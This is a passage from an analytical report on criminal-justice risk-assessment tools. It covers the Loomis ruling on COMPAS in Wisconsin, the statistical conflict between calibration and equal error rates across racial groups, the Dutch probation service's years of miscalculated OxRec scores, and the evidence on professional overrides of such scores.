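Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS takes sex into account. He argued that the program treats being male as a risk factor, while the state's lawyers argued that it only compares each person with others of the same sex. The court accepted either method, because men reoffend more often than women and a tool that ignored this would misclassify both. It also found no proof that Horne had relied on Loomis's sex.

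Loomis might have done better with a claim under equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination, but he did not make one. In Craig v. Boren (1976), the US Supreme Court used that rule to strike down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21, even though the state had statistics supporting the difference.

### Permitted uses and required warnings

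Under the ruling, a judge may use COMPAS to identify low-risk people who could receive a sanction other than prison, to assess whether someone can safely live in the community under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to impose. The score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe and effective. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

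These permitted and forbidden uses overlap. When the choice is between probation and prison, a judge who decides that supervision would be unsafe has decided on prison. The court may have hoped that judges would use low scores to keep some people out of prison without using high scores to send others there, but judges in Virginia seem to have treated the lack of a low-risk mark as a reason for a longer sentence.

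COMPAS does not propose a sanction, so it only informs the judge's decision. The court added a duty to give reasons, but this duty is the reverse of Kentucky's, because judges must show that factors other than the score support the sentence.

Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must state these limits and give the judge five warnings:

- Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weighs facts and calculates scores.
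- The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
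- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. She took considering a score to mean weighing it along with other factors, and relying on it to mean depending on it.

### Whether an appeal court can tell the difference

An appeal court can identify a judge who openly treats the score as decisive, but it would find it much harder to tell whether a judge who lists four good reasons for prison would have chosen prison without the score. Suppose judges sentence 200 people with similar crimes and records, and see a high score for half of them and no score for the rest. They imprison 66 of the 100 people with a score and 60 of the 100 without. Seeing the scores led to about six more prison sentences, but the judges can give adequate reasons in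 all 66 cases, and nobody can tell which six people would otherwise have avoided prison.

In Loomis, the main evidence was Horne's statement that the score had made no difference to the sentence. He may well have been right, given Loomis's record, but judges' accounts of whether a score influenced them are not reliable, as Virginia's sentencing records suggest.

The requirement of independent reasons is also easy to meet, because COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history. A judge who cites a long record and then a high score partly cites the same arrests twice. Loomis's lawyer conceded that if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS, he would not have challenged the sentence, which left the court with little reason to overturn it.

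A score can also change how a judge sees the other factors. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020), Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges a written case to sentence, varying whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the case included risk assessment information. The share of judges who imprisoned the poorer defendant was about 46% without that information and 61% with it. For the richer defendant, the share fell from about 60% to 44%.

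One likely explanation is that judges first saw poverty as a reason to blame the defendant less, and then, once they were thinking about risk, as a sign of future crime. The judges were responding to a written case and might act differently in court. Even so, the result is awkward for the Wisconsin ruling, because a judge might honestly name a defendant's unstable work history as an independent reason for prison when the score had led the judge to treat it as a reason for severity rather than leniency. Under European Union law, the question is instead when advice has in effect become the decision.

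In 2010, the Indiana Supreme Court had set a limit that looks easier to enforce, encouraging judges to use assessment scores to decide how a person serves a sentence, but not its total length. In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana*, a 20-year-old convicted of receiving stolen property had scored 41 on the LSI-R, in the high category, and got six years, with two suspended. The court unanimously upheld the sentence. Under its ruling, a score is neither an aggravating factor, which justifies a heavier sentence, nor a mitigating one, which justifies a lighter one. The court pointed out that the LSI-R's manual describes it as "never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

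The rule can also work against defendants. In Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010), decided the same day as *Malenchik*, a man convicted of child molesting complained that the judge had not treated his relatively low LSI-R score as a mitigating factor, which *Malenchik* did not allow.

An appeal court can check whether a judge named the score as an aggravating factor. But Indiana's judges may consult the score when deciding how a sentence is served, including whether to suspend it. The score can therefore influence how much of a sentence a person spends in prison, even though it cannot lengthen the sentence itself. Of two people with six-year sentences, one might spend four years in custody and the other none.

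### Testing the warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the Wisconsin court's warnings on 878 Americans who had served on juries. The participants decided whether to grant bail in 50 real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. The warnings changed their estimates of the chance of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the people who reoffended within two years. Plainer wording made no real difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were.

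Participants followed the advice less when the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, but they also became more likely to reject the advice when it was closer to the truth. A warning can make people more suspicious of a tool in general without helping them recognise its mistakes.

The warnings may have had little to correct. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found that machine advice had only a small effect on laypeople's predictions in an earlier experiment. Bail is also a yes-or-no choice, so a participant can lower an estimate from 60% to 55% without changing the decision. A sentencing judge who made the same adjustment could take a month or two off the sentence. On the other hand, a judge who sees the same five warnings on every report probably pays them less attention than a volunteer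 reading them for the first time. The Wisconsin court required the warnings without any evidence that they would work. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes this as a common weakness in rules that rely on human oversight.

The five warnings do not include how many people with a given score reoffend. Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024), in *Code is law*, calculated this for 1,440 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, of whom 514 reoffended within two years. They looked at what would have happened if judges had jailed everyone at or above a given COMPAS score.

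| Jail everyone with a score of at least | Jailed but would not have reoffended | Released and reoffended | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 577 | 73 | 650 |
| 7 | 239 | 275 | 514 |
| Nobody jailed | 0 | 514 | 514 |

With a cut-off of four, 57% of the people jailed would not have reoffended. A cut-off of seven produced as many mistakes as releasing everybody. A cut-off of nine, near the top of the scale, produced the fewest mistakes.

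Engel and colleagues call this a bias against defendants, which is true only if jailing someone needlessly is as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. They accept that a legislature might reasonably weigh these errors differently. They object mainly that no legislature has made that choice, and that judges who see a score of four do not learn how it affects defendants. When they retrained the model to make as few mistakes as possible, it would have released 82% of those who did not reoffend but jailed only 39% of those who did. It made 478 mistakes, 36 fewer than releasing everybody would.

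### Why two measures of racial fairness conflict

The warning about minority offenders refers partly to an analysis of Broward County that ProPublica published seven weeks before the ruling. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high COMPAS rating. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low rating. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

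Northpointe replied that a rating meant much the same for both groups. Among those rated medium or high, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sets of figures are correct, and they differ because about 51% of Black defendants reoffended overall, compared with 39% of white defendants.

In an invented example, two groups have 100 people each. In both groups, 60% of people rated high risk and 20% of people rated low risk reoffend, so the rating is equally well calibrated for each.

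| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 75 | 50 |
| Rated high and reoffended | 45 | 30 |
| Rated low | 25 | 50 |
| Rated low and reoffended | 5 | 10 |
| All who reoffended | 50 | 40 |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Share of reoffenders rated low | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

Harmless people in Group A are almost twice as likely to get a high rating as harmless people in Group B, although the rating means the same in both groups.

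The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this does not depend on the particular numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of people rated high who reoffend, and *t* the share of reoffenders rated high. In a group of one, the reoffenders rated high make up *pt*. Everyone rated high makes up *pt*/*v*, so the non-reoffenders among them make up *pt*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by all the non-reoffenders, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

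false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

For Group A, this is 1 × 0.667 × 0.9 = 0.6. For Group B, it is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.33. If two groups have the same *v* and *t* but different *p*, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool's high ratings are never wrong or it rates no reoffender high.

A state could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for Group A. A high rating would then mean a greater risk in Group A than in Group B, and two people with the same score could get different ratings because of their race. Courts would very probably hold this unconstitutional.

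Calibration matters most to a judge who wants to know how likely a defendant is to reoffend, while the false positive rate matters most to a defendant who is rated high risk but would not have reoffended. Calibration is also only as reliable as the records used to measure it. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, a score can match arrest rates in both groups and still exaggerate how often Black defendants reoffend.

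The Wisconsin court accepted the use of sex on calibration grounds, because ignoring it would make the scores less accurate. On race, it gave judges a warning but no advice on how to use it. A judge can therefore either ignore the warning or mentally lower a Black defendant's score, which means adjusting the sentence by race.

### American law in 2026

The law on risk scores still varies by state. The US Supreme Court declined to review Loomis in 2017, so the decision binds only Wisconsin's courts. The Kansas Court of Appeals took a stricter view of secrecy that year in State v. Walls, holding that a defendant was entitled to see his complete LSI-R assessment, not just a summary of the scores.

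Iowa's courts have avoided the constitutional question. In one week of December 2018, the state's Supreme Court rejected three challenges because the defendants had not objected at sentencing, according to the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018). In one of them, *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), prosecutors had recommended a suspended sentence for burglary, but the judge imposed up to ten years in prison. The judge received only one line from the tool, stating that Guise needed intensive supervision. Justice Brent Appel agreed that Guise had objected too late, but wrote that Iowa law does not allow conclusions to be "paraded around our courtrooms without statistical context".

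In *State v. Headley* (2019), the Iowa Supreme Court held that risk assessments are "pertinent information", which state law requires judges to examine before sentencing. It again left the due-process question open because the defendant had not raised it in time. In *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025), the defendant instead complained that the judge had not recognised his own power to consider risk information, and the Iowa Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing.

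A defendant in Iowa therefore has to object at the sentencing hearing, and needs a lawyer who knows enough about the tool to do so. Guise's lawyer might have had a good reason not to object, since arguing about a single line in the report would have drawn the judge's attention to it.

Under Louisiana's parole rule, a moderate score is enough to deny release whatever the other evidence shows. The Wisconsin court warned against using scores this way, but its decision is not binding in Louisiana, and American courts generally require less procedural protection for parole than for sentencing.

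## The Netherlands: a faulty algorithm in probation officers' advice

From 2018, Dutch probation officers used OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool. Researchers at the University of Oxford developed it and published its weights, so anyone can recalculate a result. Eric Loomis, by contrast, could not check how COMPAS had weighed his answers, because the company kept the formula secret. Even though OxRec's formula was public, the probation service's software calculated the score incorrectly from the start, and nobody noticed for about seven years.

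The Inspectorate of Justice and Security, the Dutch government's supervisor of the justice system, found the errors in 2025. It published its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), on 12 February 2026, and the probation service stopped using OxRec the same day.

### One report, from interview to court

Three organisations share probation work in the Netherlands, and prosecutors, courts and the prison service ask them for advice. Suppose the police arrest a man for burglary and the prosecutor requests a report. A probation officer reads the records and talks to the man and people around him. The officer then works through the RISC, a questionnaire on nine areas of life, including housing, money, relationships, addiction and attitude.

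Next the officer must complete OxRec. Its 13 questions cover sex, age, time in prison, present and past violent offences, marital status, education, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol, drugs and mental health. The screen then shows the chance of reoffending within one and two years, for any crime and for violent crime. In an invented example from the Inspectorate, the two-year figures are 36% for any crime and 7% for violent crime. The software labels the general risk medium (30% to 50%) and the risk of violence low (under 10%).

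Officers enter their final judgment of the risk immediately after the software shows these results. They may adopt OxRec's category or depart from it with reasons. The percentage and category go into the report automatically, so an officer who disagrees cannot leave them out. In the report, officers also advise on conditions that might lower the risk, such as treatment or a ban on visiting a certain place. The prosecutor can use the report when deciding what sentence to demand, and the judge can use it when passing sentence.

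Probation officers could depart from OxRec's advice but had to give reasons. Judges were free to disregard it, but they received it twice, as a percentage and as part of the officer's judgment. If the two matched, they could look like independent opinions even when the officer had simply adopted the score. The Inspectorate found references to OxRec in 97 published judgments, all about general reoffending. The true number is higher, because Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments.

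### A Swedish formula adjusted for Dutch use

The Oxford researchers built OxRec from the records of 37,100 people who left Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They used Cox regression, a statistical method that accounts for both whether and how soon each person reoffended. Each answer adds to or subtracts from a total, which a formula turns into a percentage.

The probation service asked the developers to test OxRec on Dutch data before adopting it. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) followed 9,072 people released from Dutch prisons and 6,329 others whom probation officers had assessed in 2011 or 2012. The Swedish formula predicted far too many crimes. Within two years, 59% of the Swedish group had reoffended, compared with 44% of the Dutch prisoners and 28% of the others.

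The researchers therefore recalibrated the formula. They lowered the starting risk and shrank all the Swedish weights by the same proportion, with separate figures for prisoners and for everyone else. This made the average prediction match the average outcome, but it could not improve the ranking of people within either group. For violent reoffending, the AUC was about 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands, and Beaudry and colleagues found 0.71 in England. OxRec therefore seems to perform about as well as the tools American courts use.

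For general reoffending within two years, the Dutch formulas are:

risk for prisoners = 1 − 0.4450^exp(0.8604 × *T*)

risk for everyone else = 1 − 0.5612^exp(0.7741 × *T*)

Here *T* is the person's total after a small fixed adjustment, and exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The figure 0.4450 means the formula predicts that 44.5% of prisoners with a total of zero will stay out of trouble for two years.

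### The wrong formula for the wrong people

The probation service's programmers swapped these formulas, so the software used the prisoners' formula for people who had not been in prison and the other formula for prisoners.

Suppose the burglary suspect has not been in prison and his total is −0.73. The correct formula gives 0.7741 × −0.73 = −0.565, and exp(−0.565) is 0.568. Raising 0.5612 to that power gives 0.72, so his risk is 28%, which is rated low. The software would have used the prisoners' formula, which gives 35%, rated medium. The table, calculated from the published formulas, shows the effect of swapping the formulas at three levels of risk.

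| Total | Formula for people not in prison | Formula for prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| −1.23 | 20%, low | 25%, low |
| −0.73 | 28%, low | 35%, medium |
| 0.04 | 45%, medium | 57%, high |

The software gave people who had not been in prison the result in the right column instead of the middle one. It gave prisoners the result in the middle column instead of the right one, apart from a further adjustment for the length of the prison term. When Fazel and colleagues tested the correct formulas, hardly anyone outside prison had a risk above 50%. With the swap, the software gave a high rating to people in this group whose correct figure was only about 40%.

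Another error hid part of the problem. The software treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they had not been in prison. Because of the swap, it then correctly applied the prisoners' formula to them. In the 2011 and 2012 data, 76% of prisoners had served less than six months, so the two errors cancelled out for most prisoners.

Correcting only the swap would therefore have made these people's scores wrong. The probation service repaired the swap in autumn 2025, according to the justice ministry's letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). The letter also mentions "some" earlier adjustments without specifying them, so it is unclear whether the short-term prisoners' scores stayed correct in the last months before the pause.

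The programmers had also entered the wrong weight for drug misuse in general reoffending, 0.512 instead of the published 0.571, which made drug users' risk look too low. This error did much less damage than the swap. On its own, it lowers a risk percentage by no more than about two points, so it would change the risk category only for people close to a cut-off.

### Missing variables and changed definitions

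The Dutch version omits two variables from the original OxRec. The probation service left out migration background because using it would distinguish directly by ethnicity, which the Dutch constitution forbids. The developers gave everybody 30.75% of this variable's weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners were immigrants, instead of estimating the formula again without it.

Omitting the variable for immigrants removed an obvious form of discrimination, but it also slightly raised the scores of the people it was meant to protect. The published formula gives immigrants a negative weight because they reoffended slightly less than other Swedish prisoners with similar records. Under that formula, a person with a migration background and a risk of about 35% would have scored roughly two points lower if the variable had remained.

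The other missing variable is severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch test data did not record it, so the formula works as if nobody has it. This has little effect on test results for a whole population, because only about 3% of the Swedish prisoners had a severe mental disorder. But it makes the estimate too low for a man with psychosis, and the software had no field for the diagnosis. The officer could override the score, but would not have known to do so without knowing about the omission.

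The Inspectorate objects that the weights in a regression depend on each other, so removing a variable or changing its definition affects all of them. It argues that the developers should have estimated the weights again, either during the Dutch test or later, from the data the probation service had collected since 2018. Fazel and colleagues chose not to, because they wanted to test the existing tool and recalibration had made its predictions match observed outcomes well enough.

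The Dutch definitions also differed from the Swedish ones for 11 of the 13 remaining variables. In Sweden, a person counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. The Swedish data recorded diagnosed alcohol problems, but the Dutch test relied on a note that someone drank a lot. The developers thought more precise definitions might improve the results, so they saw 0.68 as perhaps a minimum.

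Officers also used OxRec on people unlike those in the studies. Everyone in the Dutch test had at least one conviction, but probation officers also assess suspects, who may have none. If the burglary suspect has never been convicted, nobody in the Swedish or Dutch data was in his position.

### What the 21% counts

To estimate the combined effect of the software errors and the missing variables, the Inspectorate calculated each risk twice, once with the published formula and once as the probation service's software did it.

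| Category given by the faulty software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the published formula | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The software therefore gave the wrong category for general reoffending about 21% of the time, mostly one that was too low. When it underestimated this risk, it did so by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and when it overestimated it, by 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points. The errors for violent crime were much smaller, because the two formulas for it are more alike.

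The 21% is a share of all possible combinations of answers, not of real cases. The annex to the full report explains that the Inspectorate generated every combination, more than 2.9 million in all, and counted each one once, without recalculating the scores of real people. The ministry's letter to parliament is therefore inaccurate in describing the figure as a share of cases. The Inspectorate's own press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), is also inaccurate in referring to about a quarter of the recommendations.

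Common and rare combinations therefore affect the result equally. Women presumably make up half of the combinations, although they were 6% of the prisoners and 12% of the other people in the Dutch test. Three of the four answers about time in prison are for terms of six months or longer, but only about a fifth of the prisoners in the test had served that long. The share of real reports with a wrong category could be well above or below 21%.

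The direction of the errors may be different too. The swap made the risk look too low for prisoners who had served six months or more, and too high for people who had not been in prison. In the Dutch test data, people who had not been in prison outnumbered prisoners with terms that long by about three to one. If the caseload since 2018 was similar, the software probably overstated the general risk for more people than it understated it for, even though the Inspectorate found that most errors across the combinations understated the risk.

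The 21% also measures only how far the software deviated from the published formula. It does not include the changed definitions or the old Swedish weights, and a "correct" category in the table can still poorly predict what someone will do.

### Training officers to trust the score

In 2023 and 2024, officers used OxRec about 43,500 times a year. Their final judgment matched its category in 78% of cases. (This is close to the 78.8% in the table only by coincidence, since that figure compares the software with the published formula.)

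The probation service saw OxRec as a "mirror" for officers' judgment and a protection against gut feeling. This aim is reasonable, because officers often never learn whether the people they assessed went on to reoffend, and so have little chance to correct their own habits. A score based on thousands of similar people could partly make up for this. According to the training material, the score should only support professional judgment, and officers could depart from it.

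Other parts of the training undermined this. In a podcast for officers, the service's training academy told them that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. That is an exaggeration, since people did as well as risk tools in some comparisons. For an officer who thinks the risk is medium when OxRec has rated it low, the academy suggested checking whether the percentage was perhaps one or two points from the next category and adjusting the professional judgment accordingly. But errors averaged about five points, so a distance of one or two points meant very little.

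The Inspectorate interviewed five officers. Some said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, that it could be decisive when they were in doubt, and that it left them with less to think through and justify. Others said that they still had to justify their judgment fully and could certainly depart from the score. Five interviews are too few to establish how common either attitude was, but they suggest that officers working under the same rule had different ideas of how free they were to depart from the score.

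The Inspectorate summarises a larger study, *Validatiestudie risico- en beschermende factoren van de RISC* (2021), by Chantal van den Berg and colleagues at VU Amsterdam. They analysed which facts best explained officers' final judgments. The OxRec score and the criminal record had the most influence on judgments of general reoffending, while the OxRec score alone had the most influence on judgments of violent reoffending. The researchers still concluded that the score did not decide the outcome.

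Both conclusions are hard to test with this kind of data. OxRec uses past violent offences and time in prison, so an officer who takes a long record seriously will often agree with it. The bail judge in Dane County usually agreed with a recommendation even without seeing it. The score may also have influenced officers, because it appeared on the screen just before they decided. If officers had recorded a judgment before seeing the score, the service could have counted how often they changed their minds.

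Agreement was even higher, at 82%, for the three tools that officers use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. The Inspectorate found no errors in how the software calculated them. But their categories differ in meaning from OxRec's, and officers see the points and the category but not the percentage. A high rating on the STATIC-99R starts at a risk of 19.6%, which would be rated medium for violent crime and low for crime in general on OxRec. An officer who is used to OxRec could easily overestimate the risk that a man rated high on the STATIC-99R will reoffend.

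### Why the errors stayed hidden

A high agreement rate is not reassuring, because it would have been almost the same with correct software. Suppose OxRec gives the right category in 79 of 100 reports, and officers adopt 80% of the right categories and 70% of the wrong ones. They would then adopt about 63 right categories and 15 wrong ones, an agreement rate of 78%. If the software were repaired and officers still adopted 80% of the right categories, the rate would rise by only two points.

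Overrides might have been more revealing. Officers departed from OxRec in 22% of cases, or roughly 9,600 times a year, and had to give reasons. If the swap was distorting the scores, officers should have been raising the risk of long-term prisoners, and lowering the risk of people who had never been in prison, more often than the reverse. But each officer saw only one case at a time, so a score that seemed too high or too low looked like an ordinary difference of opinion. Only someone who sorted thousands of overrides by group, and by whether the officer had raised or lowered the risk, could have spotted a pattern, and nobody was assigned to do this.

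Officers could not have found the mistake from a single result either. OxRec's screen did not show how much each answer had contributed to the score, although the screens for the sexual-offence tools did. Even when it works as intended, a score with an AUC of 0.68 is often wrong about individuals, so an odd result was no reason to suspect the software.

A simple test would have caught the errors. The formulas have been public since January 2019, and it takes a few minutes to calculate one person's risk by hand and compare it with the result on screen. The Inspectorate found too few software tests to catch such errors, no regular checks of whether the predictions came true, and no single person or body in charge of the algorithms. Arjen Schmidt, one of its inspectors, told the broadcaster NOS that the probation service lacked the expertise to use them responsibly, according to a report that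 Waarmaarraar reposted as *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering*.

Publishing a formula therefore solves only part of the problem that Loomis raised. Outsiders can then criticise the weights, but publication does not guarantee that the software uses them. A defendant whose lawyer had read the Oxford papers would still have needed to recalculate the score to check it.

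### The dispute over the neighbourhood score

OxRec had public critics before 2025. In *Algoritmische risicotaxatie van recidive* (2020), the Dutch professor Gijs van Dijck warned that its neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. Some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background, so the score could act as a proxy for that background, which the tool is not allowed to use.

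The probation service replied the same year in an article co-written by Seena Fazel, OxRec's lead developer. The article pointed out that officers never enter ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average. The minister for legal protection told parliament that the score selected people by social and economic status, not by origin. As the Inspectorate observes, neither reply explained why the neighbourhood could not be a proxy.

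Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe (2022) gave a fuller defence in *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment*. Each step up a ten-step scale of neighbourhood deprivation raised the rate of reoffending by only 3%, while a drug use disorder raised it by about 50%. In the Swedish data, adjusting for immigrant status did not change the neighbourhood effect. They also argued that ethnic minorities made up a large part of the Dutch test group, so the overall results should have shown any systematic overestimate of their risk, but did not.

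The small effect is well supported, but it can still change a person's risk category. For example, if a man released from prison who lives in the least deprived tenth of neighbourhoods has a 9% risk of violent reoffending, which is low, the published figures imply a risk of about 11%, which is medium, for an otherwise identical man in the most deprived tenth.

The argument from the overall results is weaker, because errors for different groups can cancel out. Suppose the tool predicts a 30% risk for each of 100 people. Of the 40 with a migration background, 10 reoffend, and of the 60 others, 20 do. In total 30 reoffend, as predicted, yet the tool has overestimated the risk for people with a migration background, of whom only 25% reoffended. Fazel and colleagues accept that being certain would require testing the groups separately. Their evidence also came from the correct formulas, while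 the probation service was using the swapped ones.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent public body, considers both neighbourhood and income likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its framework, a government organisation may use them in a risk profile only if they substantially improve the predictions, no reasonable alternative exists and the benefits outweigh the harm. Nobody had compared OxRec with and without the two variables. The probation service's main defence of the neighbourhood score is that it barely changes the result, but that also means it can hardly improve the predictions substantially. The effect of removing income is unknown.

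OxRec's critics and defenders were arguing about a variable in the written formula that changed the result by a point or two. The swap, a software error, changed some results by seven points or more.

Politicians returned to the argument after the Inspectorate's report. Questions to the government recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) raised the opposing concern that deleting proven risk factors for fear of discrimination would make predictions worse. The state secretary for justice agreed that this was a risk, and replied that the probation service would remove a variable only if the distinction it made was unjustified.

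### What happened to the advice and the sentences

The Inspectorate did not study how much the wrong scores changed officers' advice, or how prosecutors and judges used that advice. Its report therefore does not show that anyone received a sentence that was too long or too short.

In his letter to parliament, the state secretary regretted the errors but argued that it was impossible to establish afterwards whether they had changed the advice, let alone the court's decisions. He reasoned that the advice always rested on a human judgment, which nobody can reconstruct later. A member of parliament asked whether the government knew of anyone who had demonstrably been punished too harshly because of an algorithm's estimate, and the government said it did not. That is weak reassurance, because nobody had looked and the government thought it impossible to find out.

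The state secretary is probably right about individual cases. An officer cannot reliably say what they would have written in 2021 if the screen had shown 28% instead of 35%. But the service could still learn a lot from large numbers of cases. The Inspectorate's suggestion of retraining OxRec on officers' answers implies that the service kept them. If so, it could run the answers through the correct formula and count how many people had received a wrong category. It could then compare officers' final judgments for people who had the same correct risk but were shown with different percentages. The study of Maryland's worksheet errors used a similar method.

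The Council for the Judiciary, which represents the Dutch courts, told the news agency ANP that judges weigh all the facts and that probation advice is only one part of them (*Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering*). In the same report, the victims' organisation Slachtofferhulp Nederland replied that any wrong estimate can have consequences, such as earlier leave from prison or lighter supervision than a person needed. *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), an internal justice ministry note to the state secretary, describes probation advice as affecting decisions on pre-trial detention and sentences.

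### The pause

The Inspectorate warned the heads of the three probation organisations in July 2025. It thought they should repair the errors as soon as possible or, failing that, suspend OxRec, but the service replied that a suspension would seriously disrupt its work. Officers kept using the tool until 12 February 2026. At the usual rate, they would have made about 25,000 more assessments in that time, though the swap was repaired partway through.

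The state secretary told parliament that stopping OxRec had taken so long because it affected the daily work of many officers, who first needed new working arrangements (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). Officers were supposed to use the tool only as a check on their own judgment, but it had become difficult to remove. The delay is easier to understand for the months when the service was checking the findings than for the period after it had confirmed them, when it could at least have warned officers and judges that the percentages were unreliable.

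Since the pause, officers have assessed the risk of reoffending with the RISC questionnaire and their own judgment, and a colleague may check the result. Prosecutors, courts and the prison service agreed to this arrangement. Officers still use the three sexual-offence tools, although the Inspectorate found that the probation service could not show it was using them responsibly. Only the STATIC-99R has been tested in the Netherlands, on data from 1995 to 2002.

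Jessica Westerik, a director of Reclassering Nederland, called the findings "confronting and valuable" on behalf of the three organisations, according to ANP's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*. The organisations accepted all the Inspectorate's recommendations, including regular tests and retraining on new data. They also promised to check all of the software before using OxRec again, to assess its effects on privacy, as the law already required, and to investigate the neighbourhood and income variables. The Inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk AI system under European Union law. The probation service had maintained that it was not AI, but is now reconsidering this.

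The government wants OxRec back in use once the service has made these improvements, because it expects the tool to make advice more efficient and consistent. In March 2026 the state secretary promised parliament an update in the autumn, which would cover how any changes to the algorithms affect public safety.

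## When probation officers and social workers override a score

Dutch probation officers departed from OxRec's category in 22% of cases, but nobody checked whether their overrides improved the assessments. Researchers in Canada and the United States found that officers using other tools mostly raised people's risk levels, and that the changed levels usually predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where a software fault displayed wrong scores and staff often decided as if they had seen the right ones.

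### The override as a procedure

The Level of Service tools, which include the LSI-R, have a built-in override. According to Frechette and Lussier (2023) in *Betting Against the Odds*, the developers added it as a compromise between a strict formula and professional judgment.

In the version for young people, the YLS/CMI, the assessor marks which of 42 risk factors apply, in areas such as family, school, friends and drug use. The total gives one of four risk levels. The assessor may then choose a different level because of information the tool does not consider. In Quebec, only social workers, criminologists and members of two other regulated professions may do these assessments (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023, *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*). They usually do them after a finding of guilt and before sentencing, so an override can influence the sentence.

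US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) after sentencing to decide how closely to supervise someone. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) describe the rules in *Risk Assessment Overrides*. The PCRA scores 15 factors, for a total of up to 18 points. Up to five points means low risk, six to nine low/moderate, ten to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high. The policy lists four grounds for changing the level: a sexual offence, persistent violence, severe mental illness, and youth combined with a long criminal record. To change it for any other reason, the officer must write a full justification. The PCRA's level is therefore advisory, but every override requires reasons and a supervisor's approval.

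Suggested limits on overrides range from 2% or 3% to 10% of assessments. These figures come from developers and practical guidance, and Cohen and colleagues note that research has not yet established the best rate. A limit also does not help an officer decide which cases deserve an override.

### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overrides in 1954. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that he broke his leg this morning. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but this one is reason enough to ignore the prediction and conclude that he won't go.

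A probation officer might learn that a man with a high score has had a stroke and cannot leave his bed, or that a man with a low score has bought a gun and threatened his former wife. These facts are part of what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call U, the useful information missing from the record.

Meehl's example is persuasive because anyone can check the fact and its effect is almost certain. Most of what an officer notices, such as a sullen manner or a lack of motivation, is much less reliable. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that people who are free to make exceptions make so many that more are wrong than right.

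In an invented example, a tool rates 1,000 people low risk, and 100 of them will reoffend. Ten of the 100 have a "broken leg", a fact that makes a new crime practically certain. An officer who raises the risk level of only those ten is right every time. A second officer believes that 100 people have broken legs, including the same ten, and raises the level of them all. Of the other 90, about eight will reoffend, as would be expected if they had been picked at random from the rest of the low-risk group. The second officer has raised the level of 18 people who will reoffend and 82 who won't.

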